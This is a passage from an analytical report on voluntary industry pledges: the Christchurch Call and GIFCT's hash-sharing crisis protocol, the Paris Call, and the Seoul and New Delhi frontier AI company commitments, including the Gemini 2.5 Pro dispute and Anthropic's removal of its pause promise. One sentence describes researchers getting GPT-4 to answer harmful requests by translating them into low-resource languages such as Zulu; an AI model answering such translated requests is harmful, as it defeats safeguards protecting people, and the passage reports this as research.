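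5. A signatory that misses a report gets a reminder, then a public suspension, and loses its place if it still hasn't reported after six months. Removing a company for bad conduct is harder, because somebody has to investigate the complaint and hear the company's side. The older schemes in oil, mining and private security have procedures for expelling or suspending members, but they also have permanent staff. A pledge announced at a summit could begin with missed reports, which one official with a calendar can police.

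## Pledges without a monitor: the Christchurch Call and the 2018 Paris Call

Neither the Christchurch Call nor the 2018 Paris Call has an official who chases missing reports, yet both have lasted more than seven years. Supporters of the Christchurch Call have also built an emergency procedure that companies still use. The two pledges are a fair test of what governments can get by bringing companies together and trusting them to keep their word.

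### The Christchurch attack and the Paris summit

The Christchurch gunman streamed 17 minutes of his attack live on Facebook. People viewed the stream about 4,000 times before Facebook removed it, according to Sharing4Good's *Christchurch Call*. The copies reached far more people. *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding* (Wolbers, 2024) reports that platforms such as YouTube, Twitter, Facebook and Reddit removed millions of them in the first 24 hours. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of which it blocked during upload, so about 300,000 got through on that platform.

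Two months later, on 15 May 2019, 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies adopted the Call in Paris, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*. By September another 32 countries and international organisations had joined, according to the New Zealand foreign ministry's *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders Week*. The United States stayed out at first because of concerns about free speech. It joined in May 2021, under President Biden, but said it would do nothing to violate the First Amendment.

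Some of the 25 promises in the Christchurch Call are so broad that nobody could say when a supporter had kept them. Governments promised, for example, to counter the causes of extremism through education and "the fight against inequality". Two others were more concrete, and supporters acted on both within months. Companies promised to coordinate their work, for instance by investing in their industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Governments and companies jointly promised to respond quickly after an attack, perhaps with a shared crisis protocol.

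### From an attack video to a shared fingerprint

In September 2019 Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook, who then chaired GIFCT, presented plans to turn it into an independent organisation with its own staff. At the same event Jacinda Ardern announced a crisis plan for governments and companies, and at a workshop that December participants practised responding to an attack, according to Scoop's *Shared Crisis Response Protocol*.

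The Call's protocol coordinates governments and companies, while GIFCT has its own procedure for dealing with the footage. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the current version, which dates from September 2025. When an attacker has filmed the violence, it works like this:

1. GIFCT or one of its members learns of an attack and finds signs that the attacker's footage is online. GIFCT and its members alerted one another to 113 violent incidents in 2025.

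2. GIFCT's Operating Board decides whether to activate the procedure. Footage can qualify if the attacker or an accomplice made it and it shows a murder or attempted murder. Meta, Microsoft, YouTube, Discord and Twitch held the board's seats for 2026, so companies make this decision themselves.

3. GIFCT tells its members and the relevant governments that the footage is circulating.

4. A company that finds the video on its service uses software to produce a hash, a string of numbers that serves as a digital fingerprint. Nobody can rebuild the video from it. The company adds the hash to a shared database under a label for that attack, without passing on any data about its users.

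5. When somebody uploads a video to another member's service, that service can hash it and look for a match in the database. If there is one, a human reviewer checks the video and the company applies its own rules. Adding a hash does not automatically remove anything from another service.

6. Afterwards, GIFCT sends its members a bulletin about the attack and holds a debriefing for governments and civil society groups.

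At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items. Before 2019 it covered only material from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, so the Christchurch video would not have qualified. GIFCT widened the rules that year to include attackers who film their own violence. Not every member uses the database. GIFCT names 23 services that have connected or are connecting to it. TikTok, which joined GIFCT in 2025, is not among them.

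New Zealand also has to fit its own procedure to several international ones. The Department of Internal Affairs' *How NZ responds to online crises* mentions the Call's protocol, GIFCT's and a voluntary European Union protocol, which now operates alongside a binding EU regulation on terrorist content. Officials choose between three levels of response, based on the potential harm to New Zealanders and how fast the material is spreading. Their example of the middle level, which involves extra monitoring, is the October 2019 attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. GIFCT activated its full procedure that day. The lower level is a reasonable choice for a country on the other side of the world, but it shows that governments may rate the same attack differently.

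### How the procedure worked after Buffalo

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, which belongs to Amazon, one of the Christchurch Call's original supporters. Twitch stopped the stream within two minutes, according to *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer 2022). GIFCT activated its procedure the same day.

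| Attack | Service | Time live | Hashes in the database, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Facebook | 17 minutes | 90,772 |
| Halle, October 2019 | Twitch | 35 minutes | 32,258 |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | Twitch | Under 2 minutes from the first shots | 46,280 |

The Halle and Buffalo attacks make the fairest comparison because Twitch carried both streams, and it reacted much faster to the second. But two attacks are not many to judge by, and Twitch had good commercial reasons to improve after Halle whether or not its owner had signed the Christchurch Call.

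The video kept spreading after the stream was stopped. The Washington Post reported that only 22 people had watched it live, but that a copy on Streamable, a smaller video site, drew more than three million views before the site removed it. One Facebook post linking to that copy collected 46,000 shares and stayed up for more than ten hours. A database of hashes, or video fingerprints, is poorly suited to catching such a post, because the post contains a link rather than the video itself. The Call's 2019 text had suggested sharing web addresses as well as hashes. GIFCT's plans for 2026 included having a group of members look into ways of doing so.

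The hash counts do not measure success either. The largest, 119,764, is for a killing in Udaipur, India, in June 2022 that got much less attention worldwide than Christchurch. One video can have several hashes, and the totals do not show how many uploads any company blocked or how long unblocked uploads stayed up.

Counting activations has the same weakness. GIFCT activated its procedure 35 times between 2019 and the end of 2025, including 14 times in 2025. Eight of those 14 activations came in or after September, when GIFCT revised the procedure to cover a broader range of harms. Only two of the 14 let members share hashes of an attacker's footage. GIFCT (2026) has since reported another record for 2026, which could result from more attacks, more alert staff or a lower threshold for activation.

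### Free expression and removals nobody sees

Civil society groups worried from the beginning that companies would remove too much content. In *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*, Badii, Rahman and Vaughan, the co-chairs of the Call's advisory network, wrote that automated moderation had already led platforms to delete evidence of war crimes. They also pointed out that there is no standard definition of terrorist or violent extremist content. Some governments block material from activists and journalists who criticise them, and without a standard definition they could describe this as fighting terrorism. The co-chairs wanted civil society groups to take part in crisis decisions, and wanted the effect on human rights to be assessed at each stage.

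GIFCT can answer some of these criticisms. Each company decides for itself what to do with a video that matches an entry in the database, and members must let users appeal. The database rules focus on severe material on which members broadly agree. GIFCT also commissioned a human rights assessment in 2021 and has since added elected companies to its board, as the assessment recommended.

These are sensible safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell how well they work. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can see the database, so a journalist whose footage is in it by mistake may never find out. Members have given feedback on about 2 per cent of the hashes and mostly agreed with the labels, which is encouraging but is little evidence about the other 98 per cent. About three-quarters of the labels that describe behaviour concern the glorification of terrorism.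 Reviewers will find that harder to judge than footage of a killing, since a news report or protest video may show the same flags and slogans.

### An evaluation that supporters did not want published

In the Christchurch Call community consultation, about eighteen months after the summit, New Zealand and France asked supporters what they had done to carry out their promises and whether they thought the initiative was effective. This was a reasonable way to take stock, but the supporters were describing their own work, and the two governments that summarised their answers had founded the Call.

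The advisory network tried a more independent method in May 2022. It surveyed ten supporters and did its own research into whether they had kept their promises. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Google with YouTube, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. In *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports*, Crump (2024) draws partly on New Zealand government answers to an official information request to describe what happened when the network sent out its drafts.

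Some of the governments and companies objected. The Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group that belonged to the Call's advisory network, said in *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023) that the objections came from more senior staff than those who had dealt with the evaluation. The group said the network came under strong pressure not to publish the reports, including a warning that some countries would otherwise refuse to deal with it. A majority of its members voted to withhold the reports, and the group resigned in November 2023.

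The group that resigned in protest is not a neutral source, but New Zealand's government confirmed its central points. Supporters had objected, and the Call's secretariat had expressed concern that publication could undermine trust. The government declined to release the objections because doing so could damage its international relations. In its defence, it said that the network had run a pilot on its own initiative and had itself decided to publish a summary, and that leaders had since endorsed a broader evaluation process.

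Supporters were entitled to challenge mistakes in a draft, but that does not explain why the public could not read the corrected reports.

The summary that the network did publish says it was "much harder to find evidence" that supporters had done anything beyond declaring their intentions. Supporters that had acted rarely identified the work as a response to the Call. Even evaluators who had surveyed the supporters directly found it difficult to tell which actions the Call had caused.

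### The Christchurch Call Foundation

In May 2024 the founders announced the secretariat's move to the foundation, and New Zealand's public funding ended on 30 June (*Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*). The foundation received NZ$3.7 million and spent NZ$2.3 million in the year to March 2025, so it was not short of money in its first year (Charities Register, *The Christchurch Call Foundation*).

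Wolbers expected companies including Meta and Microsoft to pay for it. She argued that companies with a financial stake would take the work more seriously, and that paying would help separate committed companies from those interested only in publicity. But she conceded that the cost would be trivial for the largest firms. Her own comparison with Meta's Oversight Board, where she used to work, shows the limits of the argument. Meta has given the board more than $280 million but has carried out only 71 per cent of its recommendations. People can at least calculate that figure because the board publishes its recommendations. A foundation that relies on Meta's donations has a reason to be gentle with Meta, and would need rules to protect its evaluators before the public could trust a favourable report.

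The Call was still active in late 2026, but its chief executive was worried about the field as a whole. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026) wrote that some forums had struggled to sustain participation and that attention and resources had moved to AI. The foundation has also turned to AI. In October, Ash expected to publish within weeks a benchmark of how AI systems respond to potentially harmful conversations. If it names and scores products, the foundation will have tested AI systems more openly than anybody has tested whether the Call's supporters kept their 2019 promises.

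GIFCT grew from 39 members at the end of 2025 to 44 in November 2026. Anthropic, Roblox, Snap and TikTok were among those that joined in 2025. It received about $3.8 million that year, spent about $3.2 million and introduced compulsory membership dues. It also lost a founder, X, which left to focus on its own safety work, according to GIFCT. X, then called Twitter, was an original supporter of the Call, which asks companies to coordinate, "for instance" by investing in GIFCT. Because the Call names this investment only as an example, a company can leave GIFCT and still maintain that it is keeping its promise.

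### The 2018 Paris Call

The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace has more supporters than the Christchurch Call but commits them to less. Its nine aims are easier to assess if one identifies conduct that would clearly go against each.

| Aim | Conduct that would clearly go against it |
|---|---|
| Protect people and infrastructure from harmful cyber activity | A government shuts down another country's power grid |
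| Protect the general availability and integrity of the internet | A supporter damages systems on which the whole internet relies |
| Prevent foreign interference in elections | A government hacks a foreign political party |
| Prevent the online theft of intellectual property | A government steals designs for a domestic company |
| Develop ways to stop malicious tools from spreading | Hard to say, since "ways" could be almost anything |
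| Strengthen the security of digital products | Hard to say, since most updates do this a little |
| Support better everyday security, or "cyber hygiene" | Hard to say |
| Stop companies and other private actors from hacking back | A company attacks the people who hacked it |
| Promote international norms | Hard to say |

Even clear cases would be difficult to pursue under the Paris Call, because governments hack in secret and deny it, and the Call has no complaints procedure. Hungary and Poland, for example, both supported the Call, and leading politicians in both countries later admitted that their governments had bought Pegasus, spyware sold by the Israeli company NSO Group. One could argue that such purchases help malicious tools spread, or that police need them to catch criminals, but nobody connected with the Call had the job of deciding.

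#### Open sign-up

More than 50 states, 90 non-governmental and academic organisations and 130 companies and business groups backed the Call at its launch, according to the Council of Europe's *Paris Call on Cyberspace*. The official count of supporters has since reached 1,213, including 706 companies. The United States and the European Union joined in November 2021. Growth then slowed sharply. Global Security Mag's *Kaspersky unites with Cigref to co-chair Paris Call working group* put the total at more than 1,100 in 2021, and Barbier (2023), speaking at the United Nations for the Call's secretariat, put it at more than 1,200.

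Open sign-up has the advantage of letting in companies whose governments would never agree. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, helped lead one of the Call's working groups, although Russia had not signed. *The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, a first-anniversary tribute by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, praised principles that "every organization and government should be able to support". But because the principles are so broad, a company's support for them reveals little about how seriously it takes security.

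#### Working groups and results

France's foreign ministry set up six working groups to explore ways of keeping cyberspace stable. Kaspersky and Cigref, an association of large French organisations that use digital technology, co-chaired the sixth, which was to propose practical tools for supporters. In March 2021 the German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* recommended that each group have concrete goals and that the Call create a liaison hub and do more to reach Africa and Asia. It described the Call's strength as building the capacity to put norms into practice, which is fair. A group without concrete goals can still hold useful meetings, but there is no standard for judging whether it has succeeded.

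The Call also gives its supporters a voice in negotiations between states. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that hosts the secretariat, has used the Call's large membership to argue for a role for companies and civil society in UN talks on cybersecurity. For a company that would otherwise be excluded from those talks, this may be the most practical benefit of signing.

Effects on security itself are much harder to trace. In 2024 France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process, another non-binding initiative, to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools. The Paris Call may have influenced it, since France led both and the subject is close to the Call's fifth aim. But the Pegasus revelations had made spyware a public scandal in the meantime, and that alone could explain the new initiative.

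By 2026 the Paris Call looked more like a standing list of principles than an active programme. The Paris Peace Forum still presents it as a policy initiative with 1,200 supporters, about the same number as in 2023. In November 2026 France reused the name for a separate call on AI.

### What changed apart from the meetings

Convening works best when companies already want something that none of them can build alone, such as a shared database. Each company gains from the others' fingerprints, and a member that contributes nothing does the rest little harm. GIFCT's founders had started work on their database before Christchurch, but the attack and the Call gave them a reason to widen its rules and hire independent staff, which they did without a monitor forcing them.

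Companies also want something to announce by the time of a summit. The day before the Christchurch summit, Facebook said it would temporarily bar users from livestreaming after a single serious breach of its rules. This was a change in conduct, and the timing suggests that the summit at least sped it up. But Facebook might well have done the same without a summit, because a gunman had livestreamed a massacre on its platform two months earlier.

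The clearest recorded changes came where someone checked whether companies met set requirements. While working with GIFCT's staff on its entry requirements in 2025, six platforms made a public commitment to human rights, and three published their first transparency report. These steps are modest and concern documents more than how platforms handle videos. But GIFCT could name the requirement and count the companies that met it, which the Christchurch Call's own evaluators mostly could not do.

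Membership was not enough to keep videos linked to white supremacist attacks off TikTok. In October 2026 the company removed 37 videos and seven accounts after campaigners reported them, according to *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026), from the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE). The videos included re-enactments of mass shootings in a video game called BONELAB. A re-enactment is new footage, so its fingerprint would not match the original even if TikTok used the database. This check by outsiders covered only one company and does not show how many similar videos TikTok found by itself.

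The worst sites never sign these pledges. *Gore and Violent Extremism* (Fisher and Bradley, 2025) found that websites devoted to graphic violence host thousands of videos of terrorist attacks, free to watch and usually with buttons to download them or share them on social media. If big platforms become stricter, some of the audience may move to these sites. A fall in removals on Facebook could therefore mean that fewer people were posting attack videos, that Facebook was missing more of them, or that people were posting them elsewhere.

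GIFCT could settle part of this without a new treaty or an inspector. After each activation, it could publish when the first copy appeared, when a hash entered the database, and how long each member took to remove matching copies. Members would have to agree to supply the times, and slow companies would be embarrassed, but the public could compare one attack with the next. The Paris Call would have to start with something simpler, such as having each signatory company report one thing it has done because it signed.

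## Company commitments at the AI summits

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul took on a more specific task than the supporters of the Christchurch Call or the 2018 Paris Call. Each had less than nine months to publish a safety framework. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to tell whether the company follows it, and no official is responsible for checking.

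### The eight commitments

The UK and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit. The text in AGORA lists eight numbered commitments under three intended outcomes: companies manage the risks of their frontier models, are accountable for doing so, and are open with outsiders about how they do it.

| Outcome | No. | What each company promises | Room for judgement |
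|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risks | I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment | Assessment during training, and use of outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
| Managing risks | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them | The company chooses the thresholds |
| Managing risks | III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | No minimum safeguards |
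| Managing risks | IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy it | The company judges how much risk remains |
| Managing risks | V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this | No amount |
| Accountability | VI | Keep to I–V, with assigned roles and sufficient resources | The company decides what is sufficient |
| Transparency | VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out I–VI, and share more with trusted bodies such as its home government | It may withhold dangerous details and some commercial secrets |
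| Transparency | VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, its framework and its compliance | "if at all" |

Commitment IV has the strictest wording. Companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds, with no exception for cost or competition. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so one signatory could keep this promise while building a model that another would have abandoned.

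The frameworks were due before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Under the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The companies also commit to a list of current best practices, most of which repeat the 2023 White House commitments. Their approaches "may evolve", in which case they agree to publish updates with their reasons.

The Seoul commitments do not appoint anyone to monitor compliance. Each company must explain whether outsiders help to assess its compliance, but it need not involve any. The hosts had a recent reason to want firmer terms, because companies had reportedly been slow to act on an earlier pledge. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*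 (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher quoted in the UK government's announcement, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

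### Who published a framework

Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and the UK government added four more on 7 February 2025, three days before their frameworks were due. METR's December 2025 tally covers all twenty.

| Status | Signed May 2024 | Added February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
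| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither is a policy on severe risks from frontier models, so on a strict count twelve of the twenty signatories have published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted twelve and noted that the other eight included all three Chinese signatories.

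The deadline probably helped get some frameworks published, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all released theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first version four days before the Seoul summit, so those frameworks can't be attributed to the commitments.

Missing the deadline had no visible consequences. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026. By then, Mistral had signed another voluntary text, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has personally signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

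The duty to publish a framework applies to every signatory, and a company that does not build frontier models could have published a one-page statement saying so. A few of the eight might still argue that they were exempt, because the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed.

### What the frameworks contain

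The most detailed study of the twelve frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives the reasoning and quotations behind every score.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in risk governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who audits them. The median there was 20 per cent, and the best practices combined would score 75. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero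 for involving internal auditors.

These percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. The Seoul text does not require internal auditors, and a framework could comply fully with it and still score badly against the standards of a nuclear plant. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored only what companies had written down, and the companies' actual practices may be better or worse.

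Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but nobody can do that without knowing what counts as severe. Most companies also made no firm commitments on the biggest decisions. For instance, they wrote that they "may consider" pausing development and left it unclear who would decide.

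SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. TIME reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings than they had in October 2024. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their reasons when their approaches changed, so a company that relaxes or deletes a safeguard without explaining why may be breaking the pledge, even if it had a good reason, such as evidence that a danger was exaggerated.

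A more recent assessment by the Future of Life Institute uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. Mistral, which signed the commitments in Seoul, got an F for having no framework. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed and also has no framework, got a D−, partly because it has a dedicated safety team. The panel complained, as SaferAI had, that few thresholds were quantitative and that independent oversight was weak.

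### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

In 2025 Google faced the most fully documented accusation that a company had broken the Seoul commitments. The dates come mainly from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, in which the campaign group PauseAI makes its case against the company, and from TIME, which also reported Google's side.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, with no safety report |
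| 3 April | Gemini's head of product says the model has no report because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google did not answer questions about government testing |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, its usual safety report, which does not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | Google expands the card to 17 pages and mentions outside testers without naming them |
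| 29 August | Sixty parliamentarians publish an open letter, and Google replies through the press |

PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The letter now has 63 signatories, including MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

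Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and others. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had given the model to the UK institute only after the release on 25 March.

The case against Google is weakest on commitment I, which requires a company to assess risks before deployment. Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, and nobody has produced evidence that it hadn't. PauseAI itself alleges only that Google violated the "spirit" of this commitment. Giving a government tester the model after its public release defeats much of the purpose of outside testing, but the text calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

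Google published its report 22 days after releasing the model, but it is difficult to call the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, both wrote that signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. The Seoul text uses those words for capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Risk assessments come under the general promise of public transparency in commitment VII, which has exceptions and no deadline. The delay was still poor practice, particularly for a model that Google had given to hundreds of millions of free users within days.

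Google's "experimental" label is a weak defense. The Seoul text doesn't define deployment, but a model that anyone can use is deployed in any ordinary sense of the word.

The critics' best argument rests on commitment VIII, which requires companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing their models. The words "if at all" allow a company to answer that no government was involved, but it still has to answer. Google gave no public answer about the UK institute for five months, although a journalist had asked. It could argue that the commitment covers its general methods rather than each model. That would be more convincing if its practice had been constant, but Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, and readers couldn't tell whether it had done so this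 time. On balance, Google probably broke commitment VIII and then partly repaired the breach in August by answering a magazine.

The letter asked Google for a definition of deployment, a timetable for safety reports, and the names of outside testers with the dates of their tests. The Seoul text did not include these details, and their absence caused most of the dispute between the two sides.

Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all, but drew less attention. TIME noted that xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 and still had no safety report for it at the end of August. OpenAI published its report on a tool called Deep Research 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's. It also declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models outperformed it. That argument has some basis in Seoul's definition of frontier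 AI, which depends on the most advanced models of the day. Under such a definition, a powerful model can become exempt as soon as a better one exists.

TIME and Nolan also both dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months before the official date. The error doesn't affect the accusation, but it would affect any deadlines calculated from the summit date.

### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

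Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, set levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced a third version of the policy, which no longer contained this commitment (Anthropic 2026).

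One reason the company gave was that the industry had not come to agree on the risks, as it had hoped. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

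Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. It provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them, and an appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. The Future of Life Institute describes what is left of the pause as a "consideration" that depends on what competitors do.

#### Whether the change broke the Seoul commitments

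Anthropic had also made a promise in Seoul, and commitment IV contains no exception for competitors. Whether the new policy is compatible with it depends largely on one sentence of the Seoul text, under which the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to the three outcomes may evolve. On a broad reading, the eight commitments are the approaches, so a company may revise any of them, including the promise not to deploy, provided that it explains itself in public, as Anthropic did. On a narrow reading, a company may change its methods but must still keep the eight commitments. The bracketed words support the broad reading, but that reading leaves the pledge with hardly any fixed content, which can't be what the British government meant when it announced that companies had committed not to deploy models that were too dangerous.

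Even on the narrow reading, Anthropic would break commitment IV only by developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Deleting a sentence from its policy would not be a breach, and it is not evidence of one. It does make a breach harder to detect, because the company no longer specifies in advance when it would have to stop.

Anthropic's reasoning is partly persuasive. A careful developer that stops alone loses influence over the technology and may not make anyone safer. Dropping a promise openly is also more honest than keeping it on paper and planning to ignore it. But a promise to pause only matters if the developer keeps it when pausing is hard, and competition is the most predictable reason it would be hard. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment,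 and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

In practice, Anthropic could not rely on the Seoul commitments to keep it from acting alone, even though OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had made the same promise on the same day. Nobody was checking whether those companies would stop, each of them set its own thresholds, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

The other leading developers have loosened their promises too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if all the well-resourced developers, including those in China, do so together on verifiable terms,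 but neither offered to go first. A pledge has little effect if every company's caution depends on the least cautious company and that company hasn't signed.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. A fair judgement of the company's conduct in releasing a model therefore has to begin with the version in force on the day of release.

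### The New Delhi commitments

Five days before Anthropic announced its new policy, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, unveiled another set of company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the summit in New Delhi. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. All five American companies had also signed the earlier commitments in Seoul.

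Companies made two commitments. The first, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), is to analyse data on how people use AI and publish anonymised, aggregated findings, so that policymakers can follow the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to strengthen the testing of AI systems in more languages and cultural settings. Neither commitment covers risk thresholds, safety frameworks or the circumstances in which a company would hold back a model.

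The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees this as part of a longer shift in the summits' focus, from existential risk at Bletchley Park to the effects of AI on people's lives in New Delhi. The newer focus suits a host whose citizens speak hundreds of languages, and the two agendas overlap more than they seem to. For example, in 2023 researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu, a weakness that a developer could miss if it tests its safeguards only in English.

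*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise on languages clear, though non-binding, and credits it to years of research and advocacy. The promise is less clear about what a company must do than about its subject. Companies remain free to choose their tools and methods of evaluation, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, so a company could add a short test in Hindi and claim to have strengthened its evaluations.

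The promise on usage data is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published findings. It was also a small commitment for some signatories, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies in 2025, before the summit, of how people use their chatbots. The Seoul commitments were more demanding, because keeping them could one day mean giving up a product.

The Seoul commitments have no expiry date, and the New Delhi summit did not cancel them. But their text set only one deadline, tied to the Paris summit, and did not provide for later summits to check progress.

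### Scorekeepers without authority

No official body monitors the commitments, so researchers, journalists and legislators have done some of the monitoring. METR's tally of published frameworks is the most dependable part, because two people counting them will nearly always agree. However, the tally counts thorough and thin frameworks equally, and METR says that listing a document is not an endorsement.

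Grading the contents takes more judgement. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first, which is less reassuring than it looks, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The institute also has aims of its own. Its index gives credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing the statement on superintelligence, which it organised, so a company could keep every Seoul commitment and still lose marks. And it makes ordinary slips. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the index's table and a C+ in its text. (The underlying score of 2.28 fits the C+ better.)

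The more serious limit is that graders cannot check what happens inside the companies. The institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful, and its finding that Anthropic and Meta have put most of their frameworks into practice relies on what the companies told it. Four of the nine companies did not answer its 2026 survey, including xAI, which had answered before. Outside projects can also stop. The institute mentions two trackers run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, neither of which was updated after September 2025.

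Journalists found out when the UK institute received the model, the most useful single fact in the Gemini dispute. But Google had ignored questions on the subject in April, when only Fortune was asking, and answered in August, when sixty parliamentarians were about to publish a letter. It seems to have taken both press questions and political pressure to get an answer. An open letter gives nobody the power to demand documents, and it puts pressure only on the company its organisers choose. The missing report on Grok 4 was arguably a worse case, but PauseAI picked Google because DeepMind is based in London, the group's British director told TIME.

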